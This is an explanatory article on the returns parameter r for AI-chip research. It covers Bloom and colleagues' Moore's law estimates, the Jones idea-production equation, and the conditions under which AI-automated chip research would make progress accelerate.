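# Returns to research in AI chips: published estimates and the threshold for self-acceleration

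## What the returns parameter measures

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic involved in training and running AI systems. Their price-performance, the amount of arithmetic they do per dollar, rises with each generation because engineers and scientists keep working on the chips and on the machines that make them. The returns parameter, r, is the number of times price-performance doubles when the total amount of research behind it doubles.

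Economists have estimated r, or quantities equivalent to it, for crops, software and whole economies. The value for chips matters to people who study the future of AI because AI systems may take over much of chip research. Better chips would then run more of these systems, which would design even better chips. Under simple assumptions, progress in that loop speeds up if r is above 1, and published values for chips cluster around 5.

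### Price-performance

Price-performance is the number of arithmetic operations a chip delivers per dollar of its cost. The usual unit is FLOP per dollar, where a FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single addition or multiplication. Many data series instead use speed per dollar. For example, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks calculations per second for each inflation-adjusted dollar spent on a graphics processor, the main type of chip for training AI. The two measures rise together as long as chips stay in service for about the same time.

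Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that a dollar spent on NVIDIA's GB300 buys about 37 times as much computation as one spent on the company's P100 at its launch in 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation but has roughly 200 times the performance. Across all AI chips sold between 2023 and the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew by an average of 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. It grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then nearly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. A growth rate estimated from a few years of data therefore depends heavily on which years it covers.

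Price-performance also depends on what sellers charge. NVIDIA's prices include a large profit margin, whereas Epoch AI values Google's in-house chips at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's GB300, but some of that gap comes from counting NVIDIA's margin. If a chip company raises its margin, measured price-performance falls even though the chips perform as well as before.

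### Research effort and cumulative research input

Several kinds of company do chip research. Designers such as NVIDIA decide how the circuits on a chip fit together, manufacturers such as TSMC develop the processes that print those circuits onto silicon, and toolmakers such as ASML develop the printing machines. A full count of research spending has to include all three. The best-known count, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), does so, covering 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment manufacturers from around the world. The paper uses it to study Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

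Research effort is the input for a single year. Bloom and colleagues calculate it by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker. If firms spend $10 billion in a year when such a worker earns $100,000, research effort is 100,000 "effective" researchers. The firms may have employed fewer people than that, since some of the money went on equipment and materials. Dividing by the wage avoids counting higher pay as more effort. It also gives less weight to less talented researchers, if firms pay them less.

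Cumulative research input is the total of all effort up to a given date. If an industry has employed 1,000 researchers for ten years, its yearly effort is 1,000 researcher-years and its cumulative input is 10,000. If it then hires another 1,000 people, yearly effort doubles at once, but cumulative input takes five more years to double. The two grow at the same rate only when effort has been growing at a steady percentage rate for a long time. An industry whose research staff doubles every decade will eventually see its cumulative input double every decade too. Researchers who have only growth rates to work with rely on this match.

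### Defining r

If r is 5, doubling all the research ever done on chips doubles price-performance five times, a factor of 32. If r is 0.5, the same doubling of research yields half a doubling, a factor of about 1.4. Quadrupling the research multiplies price-performance by 1,024 if r is 5 and by 2 if r is 0.5.

Doubling price-performance requires the total research done so far by everyone to grow by about 15% if r = 5, and to quadruple if r = 0.5.

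Behind r lies an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to estimate the equation, give it in a form equivalent to this:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the technology's output measure, such as price-performance, I is research effort in a given year, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The difficulty parameter, β, measures how quickly further proportional improvement gets harder as the technology improves. Each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that a fixed team can achieve by about 13% if β is 0.2, and by 75% if β is 2. The parallel-research parameter, λ, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, there is no duplication, and doubling the number of researchers in a given year doubles that year's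 progress. At lower values, some of their work overlaps, so progress less than doubles.

The returns parameter is the ratio of the two, r = λ/β. When λ is 1, the equation implies that A is proportional to cumulative research input raised to the power 1/β, which is the doubling rule above. For other values of λ, the rule still holds if effort grows at a steady rate, because A then grows λ/β times as fast as effort. Data from a period of steady growth can therefore identify the ratio but not λ and β separately. For example, given the same steady growth in effort, a field with λ = 1 and β = 0.2 would have the same long-run growth in A as one with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1.

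(The letter is a trap for anyone reading further. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r for 1 + λ − β, which comes to 1.8 in a case where λ/β is 5.)

The value of r depends on which output and input are measured. Suppose research effort doubles every ten years, while transistor counts double every two years and FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half. Then r is 5 for transistor counts and 4 for FLOP per dollar. Bloom and colleagues measured transistor counts, so their result applies to FLOP per dollar only to the extent that the two have grown at the same rate.

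Research input is harder to measure than output because, as Erdil and colleagues point out, researchers often do not know whose work to count. They cite the price of light, which has fallen enormously, partly because of electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Bloom and colleagues gave up on this case because they could not build a research series that covered all the relevant work. The problem is milder for chips, but advances in other branches of materials science can still end up in a processor. Leaving such work out makes an estimate of r wrong only if that work grew faster or slower than the work that was counted.

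Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that the research dollars in the Moore's law study pay for physical capital as well as labour. An r for labour alone, with equipment held fixed, would be lower. Because AI systems would supply the labour, the two versions of r can lead to different conclusions about automation.

### The chip-technology loop

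Suppose AI systems can do the thinking work of the engineers at NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. They improve a chip's design or the process for making it, so the new chips do more operations per dollar. An AI company with the same budget can then run more copies of its AI researchers, or train more capable ones, and those researchers go back to work on chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls this the chip-technology loop.

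Better chips have helped speed up chip research for decades. Chan and colleagues observe that they already power better chip-design tools. But humans did most of the research, so a better chip added only a little to the supply of researchers. If AI did the research, that supply would grow at roughly the same rate as chips' price-performance.

The world's computing power can grow through better chips or through more of them, and r for chip research concerns only better chips. A second factory identical to the first doubles the number of chips, but a dollar spent on chips buys the same computation as before. Forethought treats making more chips as a chip-production loop, in which robots build factories, the factories make chips, and the chips run AI systems that design better robots. This loop needs physical labour on a huge scale, and new factories take years to build.

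The parameter r relates improvement to the research done, not to the time it takes, so it doesn't depend on the delays that limit how fast the feedback loop runs. In the software loop, better AI algorithms give more or better AI researchers on existing chips, and those researchers find better algorithms. Forethought puts the main delay there at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model. Chip improvements take longer to have an effect. Manufacturers can often start printing a new NVIDIA design immediately, but a new generation of ASML machines has to be built and installed first, and in either case it takes many months to print enough chips to matter.

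### Where the question came from

The idea of machines improving machines goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 article Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

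Good's argument was about intelligence in general. Twenty years later, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, made a version about chips. Chalmers (2010) calls it the "speed explosion" in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of both arguments. Suppose that processor speed doubles every two years and that human-level AI systems take over the design work. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year, the next six months, and the next three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed would in theory have passed every finite level. Chalmers says physical limits would stop this well before then.

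The arithmetic assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work as the one before. Good's argument makes a matching assumption, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considers this perhaps the most promising place to attack the argument. If a 10% gain in intelligence leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, each generation still improves on the last, but intelligence never rises much more than a fifth above its starting level.

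A feedback loop accelerates progress only if it is strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that people on each side of the debate write down explicit curves for the return on investment in intelligence, so that these could be tested against history. Later work has mostly used the economists' equation. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) uses r to compare the software and chip-technology loops. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several sectors at once and find that growth becomes explosive if the feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

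### The puzzle about chips

The chip industry's record seems to count against the speed explosion. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling transistor counts every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort that produced it, fell by an average of 6.8% a year in chips, compared with 5.3% a year for the American economy as a whole since the 1930s. Moore's law became the standard example of ideas getting harder to find.

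The same paper also estimates β for each field, with λ set to 1. For chips β is 0.2, which makes r 5. For the economy as a whole β is 3.4, which makes r about 0.3. For corn, soybeans, wheat and cotton, β runs from 2.5 to 7.2 and r is at most 0.4, except in one of the two cotton series, where research productivity rose. Samples of publicly traded companies give an r between 0.6 and 1.1. Research productivity has fallen faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet a doubling of cumulative research appears to produce about fifteen times as many doublings of the technology in chips.

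## The condition for self-acceleration

The puzzle comes from comparing research productivity year by year. Transistor counts double about every two years, but the rates Bloom and colleagues report imply that technology in the American economy as a whole takes more than forty years to double. Each time the technology doubles, research productivity falls by about 13% in chips and about 90% in the whole economy.

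Whether a feedback loop speeds up progress depends on how much research productivity falls with each doubling of price-performance. Each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers that a given budget can run. If the number of researchers doubles and each becomes only 13% less productive, progress speeds up.

### Deriving r

In calculus notation, the equation behind r, which Erdil and colleagues call the Jones law of motion, is:

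(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of price-performance, A. On the right, I is yearly research effort, β is the difficulty parameter and λ is the parallel-research parameter.

Suppose price-performance grows at a steady rate, g_A, and research effort at a steady rate, g_I. The left side is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. That happens only if the growth in effort exactly offsets the growth in difficulty:

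λ × g_I = β × g_A

Rearranging gives g_A = (λ/β) × g_I, so price-performance grows r times as fast as research effort.

An industry moves towards this balance even if it starts elsewhere. When price-performance grows too fast for the available effort, difficulty rises faster than effort, and growth slows. When price-performance grows too slowly, difficulty rises more slowly than effort, and growth speeds up. The gap halves in roughly the time it takes effort to double if λ = 1, and in twice that time if λ = 0.5. Erdil and colleagues therefore warn that dividing one growth rate by the other can give a misleading r when λ is small.

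The rule about cumulative research comes from the same equation. Multiplying both sides by A^β gives:

A^(β−1) × dA/dt = θ × I^λ

The left side is the rate at which A^β/β changes. Adding up both sides from an earlier date to a later one gives:

(later A)^β − (earlier A)^β = βθ × (total of I^λ between the two dates)

When λ = 1, the total on the right is the research input between the two dates. If the first date is the start of the field, when A was close to zero, A^β is proportional to cumulative research input. A is therefore proportional to cumulative input raised to the power 1/β, which is the doubling rule that defines r.

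The starting date matters a lot for chips. With β = 0.2, A has to grow 100,000-fold before A^β grows tenfold, so research from before the first year of a data series can remain a large part of the total for decades. An estimate that leaves out this earlier research overstates the number of doublings of cumulative input and therefore understates r.

### When AI does all the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on chips. A fixed budget pays for their computation, and each AI researcher uses a fixed amount of it. The number of researchers is then proportional to A, so A can take the place of I in the equation:

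growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as chips improve. If λ equals β, growth stays at a constant percentage rate. If λ is less than β, growth slows down, even though the number of researchers keeps rising. According to Ord, Solomonoff and later the roboticist Hans Moravec made the same substitution in their models of AI speeding up Moore's law.

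In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) find the same three outcomes in a model of AI software. They add up all the ways a technology's level affects how fast it improves, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1. For chips, existing technology contributes 1 − β directly, and the AI researchers that run on the chips contribute λ. With β = 0.2 and λ = 1, the direct contribution is 0.8, so a fixed number of human researchers could not sustain even a constant growth rate. AI researchers raise the total to 1.8.

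With λ = 1, each doubling of price-performance takes 2^β times as much research as the one before, but there are twice as many researchers to do it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^β/2, or 2^(β−1), times as long as the one before.

With β = 0.2, each doubling needs about 15% more research than the last. If the number of researchers also doubles each time, each doubling takes about 57% as long as the last. With β = 1, each doubling needs twice as much research, so it takes just as long. With β = 2, it needs four times as much and takes twice as long. With β = 3.4, the value for the economy as a whole, each doubling would take more than five times as long as the last.

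Solomonoff's speed explosion is the case where β = 0, and Bloom and colleagues found a value close to 0 for chips.

The table below assumes that the first doubling after AI takes over needs two years.

| λ | β | r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for the first five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no limit | 0.50 | 3.9 years |
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.57 | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.76 | 6.2 years |
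| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 62 years |

When r is below 1, feedback from AI researchers still slows the decline in growth, but isn't strong enough to reverse it. With β = 2, each doubling would take twice as long as the last with AI researchers, compared with four times as long with a fixed number of human researchers.

Forethought gives the growth of the human population as a historical example of r above 1. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, but about 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people could farm more land, and they also found better ways to farm it, so doubling the population more than doubled the output that could support the next generation.

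### How quickly progress accelerates

The table includes two cases in which r is 5, but progress accelerates much more slowly in one than in the other. In the slower case, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. Researchers duplicate so much of each other's work that doubling their number raises the pace of research by only 41%, but each doubling of price-performance makes further progress only 7% slower. Each doubling therefore takes 0.76 times as long as the last, compared with 0.57 times in the faster case, where λ = 1 and β = 0.2.

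r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ − β determines how much it accelerates with each doubling of price-performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives both relationships in a model of AI software built on the same equation. Applied to chips with fully automated research, they mean that each 1% rise in price-performance raises the growth rate by λ − β percent, and each 1% rise in cumulative research, after allowing for duplication, raises it by r − 1 percent. If r is 5, a 1% rise in cumulative research therefore raises the growth rate by 4%, whatever the value of λ, but a lower λ means it takes more researchers to add that 1%.

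Data from a period of steady growth can't show which of these two rows applies to chips. If λ is 0.5 rather than the 1 that Bloom and colleagues assumed, their growth rates still imply an r of about 5, but a fully automated chip industry would accelerate more slowly than their β of 0.2 suggests.

The time the first doubling takes depends on how many AI researchers are available at the start, which r does not measure. If they amount to ten times the human workforce they replace, research immediately goes ten times as fast with λ = 1, or about three times as fast with λ = 0.5. This initial speedup could be large even if r is below 1 and progress slows afterwards.

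### Partial automation

AI will probably take over some parts of chip research before others. Let f be the fraction of research tasks that AI does, and suppose that a fixed number of people do the rest. In the simplest model, a 1% increase in AI labour raises total research input by f percent. Doubling price-performance then multiplies research input by 2^f rather than by 2, and the equation becomes:

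growth rate of A = constant × A^(fλ−β)

Progress accelerates if fλ is greater than β or, equivalently, if f × r is greater than 1, where r = λ/β.

With r = 5, AI needs to do more than 20% of the research. With r = 2, it needs to do more than half, and with r below 1, even full automation isn't enough. Just above the threshold, acceleration is slow. If λ = 1 and β = 0.2, each doubling takes about 19% less time than the last when AI does half the work, and 7% more when it does a tenth.

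The 20% figure depends on the rule's assumption that AI labour can always make up for a shortage of human labour. The rule sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another, to 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits the total, so the tasks that still need people become a bottleneck.

Tadepalli's model uses an elasticity of 0.61 for research on AI software. At that value, if AI does half the tasks, the bottleneck limits research output to about six times what the human researchers would produce on their own, no matter how many AI researchers there are. If AI does 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Acceleration at a fixed level of automation is therefore temporary. It can continue only if AI keeps taking over more of the remaining tasks, quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research.

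The value of 0.61 may not apply to chips, but with any value below 1, passing 20% automation would at best start a temporary acceleration. Inputs that AI can't replace, such as equipment and test production, could end it sooner.

### The recursive reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the threshold in a form that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic. An outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev's "recursive reproduction number" measures whether an improvement in AI leads to a bigger improvement in the next round of development:

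R_AI = χ × a / σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one round to the next if R_AI is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

Burtsev describes AI development in general, but the formula fits the chip-technology loop exactly if capability means the logarithm of price-performance. In the simple model of partial automation, a then equals λ, σ equals β and χ equals f. R_AI therefore equals f × r, or r with full automation.

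The existing speed of research has no effect on the threshold. More funding or more human researchers would make chips improve faster, but R_AI would stay the same. The rapid progress of chips over the past fifty years therefore isn't evidence of a strong feedback loop unless we also know how much research it took. A loop that has only just passed the threshold may also look like ordinary progress for a while.

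Feedback from AI to research can also speed up progress when R_AI stays below the threshold of 1 or exceeds it only briefly. In Burtsev's simulations, AI takes 96 years to reach a high level of capability if it contributes nothing to research. It takes 74 years in a scenario with feedback where R_AI stays below 1, and about 25 years in another where R_AI rises a little above 1 and soon falls back. These times are illustrative, since no one has measured how strong the feedback is or how quickly AI research gets harder. There is better evidence for chips, because λ/β can be estimated from their history.

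Burtsev finds that a network of organisations that learn from each other can pass the threshold even if no single member does. For example, an improvement at ASML can help TSMC improve, which can then help NVIDIA. The relevant r is therefore the one for the whole chip industry, and an estimate based on one company could be too low.

### Which way the assumptions err

The basic threshold assumes that real spending on chips stays constant. If better chips make AI more useful, companies will probably buy more of them, adding to the supply of AI researchers. Davidson and colleagues include this effect in their model as an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Leaving it out makes acceleration look harder to achieve than it is. If AI investment collapsed, assuming constant spending would instead make acceleration look easier than it is.

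Holding AI software fixed also makes acceleration look harder, because when chips and software improve together, progress can accelerate even if neither loop passes the threshold alone.

The assumption that the number of researchers is proportional to the amount of computation could err either way. An AI company with twice the computation can run twice as many copies of a model, but it can also train a better one. Forethought thinks that training better models might roughly double r. It starts from 5, reduces this to 3 on the assumption that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research, and then raises it to 6 because better chips also allow more capable AI. It settles on about 4, since returns are likely to fall as researchers use up the easier improvements. Forethought describes the work as a rough research note, and the two largest adjustments nearly cancel out. If more capable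 AI turned out to add little, the same reasoning would give a value closer to 2.

On the other side, there may be a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. The Jones equation allows for duplication, but if λ is constant, it still implies that enough researchers could produce any rate of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for the results of others.

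Trammell adds another factor, the technology for dividing up research and combining the results. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual threshold still holds. If it improves more slowly than the supply of researchers grows but faster than the technology being researched, progress accelerates more gradually. If it improves only exponentially, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

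This weakens the case for acceleration in chips more than a lower estimate of r would. An r of 5 is far enough above 1 to allow for large errors in the data, but the data come from an industry whose research effort grew about 18-fold over more than forty years. With AI researchers and constant spending, five doublings of price-performance would increase the workforce 32-fold in a few years. In Trammell's model, r above 1 is still necessary for unlimited acceleration without outside inputs, but no longer sufficient.

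The simple model also has no delays, so the speeds it predicts are far too high. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, if the first doubling takes two years, the eleventh takes less than three days. No factory could make the new chips in that time, and installing the machines to make them would take even longer.

A delay doesn't change the threshold. In Burtsev's model, R_AI still has to be above 1, but each pass through the loop can multiply an improvement by at most R_AI. If R_AI is 5 and the loop takes two years, a small initial gain, measured in doublings, can grow at most fivefold in two years. More researchers can't raise that maximum unless they also shorten the loop. Ord concludes that with a fixed delay, growth can keep accelerating but can never become infinite in a finite time. For chips, Solomonoff's four-year limit therefore disappears if designing, making and installing a new generation takes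 some minimum time.

If we assume that β stays the same when AI replaces people, it is hard to say which way the error goes. Some of the past difficulty of research may come from human limits, such as the years it takes to learn a growing field. Trammell points out that new copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share their results without years of training. But copies of one system tend to have the same blind spots, so they may duplicate each other's work more than a varied group of people would. That would lower λ and therefore r.

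Finally, the equation includes no physical limit. If β stays at 0.2, chips can keep doubling in price-performance forever, and each doubling will need only 15% more research than the last. Real chips will eventually approach limits on how small and efficient their parts can be. Forethought expects r to fall below 1 at that point, so that accelerating growth forms only the first part of an S-shaped curve. Burtsev's model behaves the same way when capability has a fixed ceiling. Close to the ceiling, research gets harder so quickly that R_AI falls towards zero.

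The assumption that chips can improve without limit therefore mainly affects how long acceleration lasts. It has little effect on whether acceleration begins, unless chips are already close to a limit. Ten doublings would make chips about a thousand times as cost-effective as when AI took over the research. Progress would keep accelerating over that whole range only if r stayed above 1, which data from existing chips cannot confirm.

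## The Moore's law study of research effort

The value of 5 for chips comes from the growth rates of transistors per chip and of the research effort behind them. Bloom and colleagues estimated both rates for 1971 to 2014, in a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020. They wanted to know whether a constant number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a constant rate, and found that for chips they clearly cannot. They calculated β only afterwards, to make sense of the differences between fields. Many possible errors in the data would change r without changing their main finding.

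### Which research counts

The research series includes firms that few people now remember, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, because leaving them out would understate early research and overstate how fast research grew. In 1971, Intel did only 0.4% of the research in the series.

Many of the 41 companies in the series also do research unrelated to chips. To exclude it, Bloom and colleagues find the share of a company's American patents that falls in H01L, the patent class for semiconductor devices, and count that share of its research spending. In their "broad" series, they do this only for conglomerates such as IBM, Toshiba and Samsung, and count all the research spending of specialists such as Intel. In their "narrow" series, they apply the patent share to every company.

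The narrow series greatly reduces Intel's recent contribution because the share of Intel's patents in H01L fell from about 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Some of the other 92% probably had little to do with better chips. But patents on how a processor organises its calculations also tend to fall outside H01L, and that work can raise FLOP per dollar without smaller transistors. The narrow series therefore matches transistor counts better than it matches price-performance.

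Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. Dividing by prices instead would usually make effort appear to grow faster, because wages tend to rise faster than prices.

According to the blog Nintil, which reworked the paper's data, the wage series rose by 92% between 1995 and 2015 while consumer prices rose by 55.5%, a gap of about one percentage point a year. If the same gap held over the whole period, using consumer prices instead of the wage series would lower r from about 5 to about 4.5.

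The series also uses an American wage, although many of the companies are based elsewhere. If pay in Taiwan or South Korea rose faster than in the United States, the series overstates how quickly research staff grew there. Nintil raises this problem but doesn't try to correct for it.

### Steady growth of 35% a year

Bloom and colleagues measure output by the number of transistors on a central processing unit, the general-purpose processor in a computer. They assume that this number doubled every two years throughout the period, rather than using its actual growth in each year. This assumption fits the long-run data well.

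Doubling every two years is a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 2). Compounded once a year, the same growth is 41%. Either figure works if the growth rate for research uses the same convention. Dividing 41% by a continuous rate for research would give an r of about 6 instead of 5.

If Moore's law slowed towards the end of the period, as many people have argued, the main finding would be stronger, since more researchers would have achieved less. But r would be lower. With the same research effort and average growth of 30% a year, it would be 4.4.

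Transistor counts are also the most optimistic version of Moore's law, according to Nintil, because other measures, such as computations per dollar, have slowed more.

### From an 18-fold rise to an r of 5

Over 43 years, a transistor count that doubles every two years doubles 21.5 times. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5.

The same calculation can be done with growth rates. The natural logarithm of 18 is 2.89, and dividing it by 43 years gives growth in effort of 6.7% a year. The paper's figure is 6.8%, because effort rose slightly more than 18-fold. Dividing 35% by 6.8% gives an r of 5.1. Bloom and colleagues round the growth in effort to 7%, so their β is 7/35, or 0.2.

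The table below shows the paper's alternative series for research effort. Each value of r is 35% divided by the series' growth rate. "Half weight" means Bloom and colleagues halved the contribution of conglomerates and of newer firms such as Micron and SK Hynix, which mainly make memory chips or chips for televisions and cars.

| Research included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Implied r |
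|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Narrow, half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Broad, half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The two rows for Intel and AMD are weak evidence about r. Intel was three years old in 1971, so most of its later growth came from becoming a large company in an industry that already existed. Other companies did most of the research behind Moore's law in 1971. Without these rows, r ranges from 4.6 to 7.3.

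That range covers only one source of error. Every row uses the same 35% for output and the same wage, so a mistake in either would shift them all in the same direction.

Only a very large error would bring r down to 1, however. For r to be 1, research effort would have to have grown about three-million-fold, as transistor counts did. Even an r of 2 would require a rise of about 1,700-fold, nearly a hundred times the baseline figure.

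### Why research productivity fell so fast

If a technology improves at a constant rate, research productivity must fall exactly as fast as research effort rises. The 6.8% annual fall in research productivity for chips is therefore the growth rate of research effort with the sign reversed.

The fall in research productivity shows that β is above zero. If β were zero, 18 times as much research would have made transistor counts grow 18 times as fast, and by 2014 they would have doubled about every six weeks. Estimating how far β is above zero also requires comparing the fall in productivity with the growth in output.

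If the industry had expanded its research by 3.4% a year instead of 6.8%, then with a β of 0.2, growth in transistor counts would eventually have settled at about 17% a year, and research productivity would have fallen by 3.4% a year. Chips would have looked better than the economy as a whole on the paper's main measure, even though r would still have been 5 and Moore's law would have been half as fast.

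Bloom and colleagues likewise argue that research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry expanded its research faster than other fields did. They think the industry kept expanding its research because so many other industries use computers, which made better chips worth the rising cost of finding improvements.

Nintil asks why research should get harder when researchers' tools keep improving. Today's chip engineers face harder problems than engineers did in 1971, but they also have far better computers. An estimate of β from historical data measures the net effect of harder problems and better tools. If chip designers still used the computers of 1971, their work would almost certainly have become harder more quickly.

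The β of 0.2 therefore already includes the help that human chip designers have had from better chips. Modelers who use this β and add AI researchers shouldn't also add a separate bonus for better design software, unless they expect the software to help more than it has in the past.

### Chips and other fields

The published version of the study gives a β of about 3.1 for the whole American economy, slightly lower than the 3.4 in the working paper. The published figure makes r about 0.32, one sixteenth of the value for chips.

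The economy-wide estimate uses a much looser measure of research. Its input is investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films. Adjusted for wages, this investment rose 23-fold from the 1930s. The estimate measures research output by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital can't explain. Total factor productivity has grown by about 1.5% a year.

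The growth of total factor productivity has also declined somewhat, so research productivity fell faster than effort rose. The working paper calculates β from the 5.3% annual fall in research productivity. Using the 4.3% annual growth in effort instead would give a β of about 2.9 and an r of 0.35. The two methods give the same result for chips only because Bloom and colleagues assume that transistor counts grew at a constant rate.

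Comparisons between fields also depend on the units used to measure output. Halving a transistor's width and length lets four times as many fit in the same area. If Bloom and colleagues had measured transistor width instead of the number of transistors on a chip, and chips had stayed the same size, output would have grown half as fast and r would have been about 2.6. Both units are valid, but the chip-technology loop requires FLOP per dollar, because that unit matches the number of AI researchers that a dollar of computation supports.

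The paper gives no β for medicine because the choice of units is too arbitrary. It measures progress against cancer and heart disease in years of life saved, and a constant number of years saved each year isn't exponential growth.

Chips may also have a high r partly because people choose Moore's law as an example, and it is famous for having lasted so long. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the speed of aeroplanes, which has improved much more slowly, may have a large β. A technology picked at random would probably have an r well below 5. This is a reason not to apply the chip figure to robots or batteries, but it doesn't make the figure wrong for chips up to 2014.

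### The yardstick of exponential growth

In *Must-Read*, a short note on an early draft of the study, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) objected to treating exponential growth as normal. That draft put the rise in research effort at 25-fold. DeLong pointed out that chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips some 32 million times as dense. Doubling it again means adding another 32 million times the original density, a far bigger step than the first doubling, so it seemed odd to him to be surprised that it took 25 times as many researchers.

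In absolute terms, chip research has become far more productive. Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so the number of transistors each researcher added to a chip per year rose about 165,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues accept that their result depends on the measure used, and say a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

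An OECD essay uses American corn to illustrate the disagreement. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from roughly 100 bushels to 150. The annual growth rate therefore fell from 1.5% to 1%. Research productivity fell when measured by percentage growth in yields, but stayed roughly constant when measured by bushels added per acre each year.

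If λ is 1, constant absolute gains from constant research imply a β of 1 in the Jones equation, so the OECD's corn example has an r of 1, exactly at the threshold for self-acceleration. Bloom and colleagues find a β of 4.5 or 7.2 for corn, which makes r about 0.2 or 0.1. The periods differ a little, but most of the gap arises because Bloom and colleagues count fast-growing research aimed at corn yields, whereas the OECD example uses American agricultural research in general. For a single crop, the choice of which research to count can change r by a factor of five or more.

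DeLong's objection affects what it means to say that ideas are getting harder to find. It affects r much less, because r compares doublings of output with doublings of research and doesn't assume that either is normal. DeLong's own numbers could be used to estimate r. A 25-fold rise in research is about 4.6 doublings, and chip density doubled 25 times, so r would be 25 divided by 4.6, or about 5.4.

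Proportional growth is also the relevant measure for the feedback loop. If AI does the research, doubling price-performance doubles the number of researchers, whether chips start with a thousand transistors or a billion.

### Research outside the counted firms

Bloom and colleagues argue that research they don't count would make research productivity in chips look better, yet they still find a steep fall. This is a good defence of their main finding but not of their β, because if outside research contributed a lot and grew faster than the industry's own, total effort grew by more than 6.8% a year and r is below 5. If total effort grew by 9% a year, for example, r would be 3.9.

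Manufacturing experience could have a similar effect. If chip companies improved partly by making more chips, research caused less of the progress than the study's estimates imply.

Correcting for other gaps in the data would raise r. If the study missed half of the research done in 1971 but none of the research done in 2014, research rose 9-fold rather than 18-fold, and r is closer to 7. To avoid this, the study included firms that later shrank or disappeared, but records from the industry's early years are harder to find.

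Nintil questions the study's choice of companies. It doubts that Broadcom or Analog Devices has ever made a chip with a record transistor count, and asks why NVIDIA doesn't feature more prominently. Apple's research spending on chips is also hard to count, because the company designs its own processors but doesn't report that spending separately.

To avoid these problems, Nintil also looks at only TSMC and the equipment makers, the companies that make it possible to fit more transistors on a chip. Their spending rose more than 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or about 8-fold after dividing by wages. Nintil reports almost the same result when adjusting for prices instead, but its own inflation figure implies a rise of about 10-fold. Nintil concludes that the paper's result stands, since the 8-fold rise matches the narrow series.

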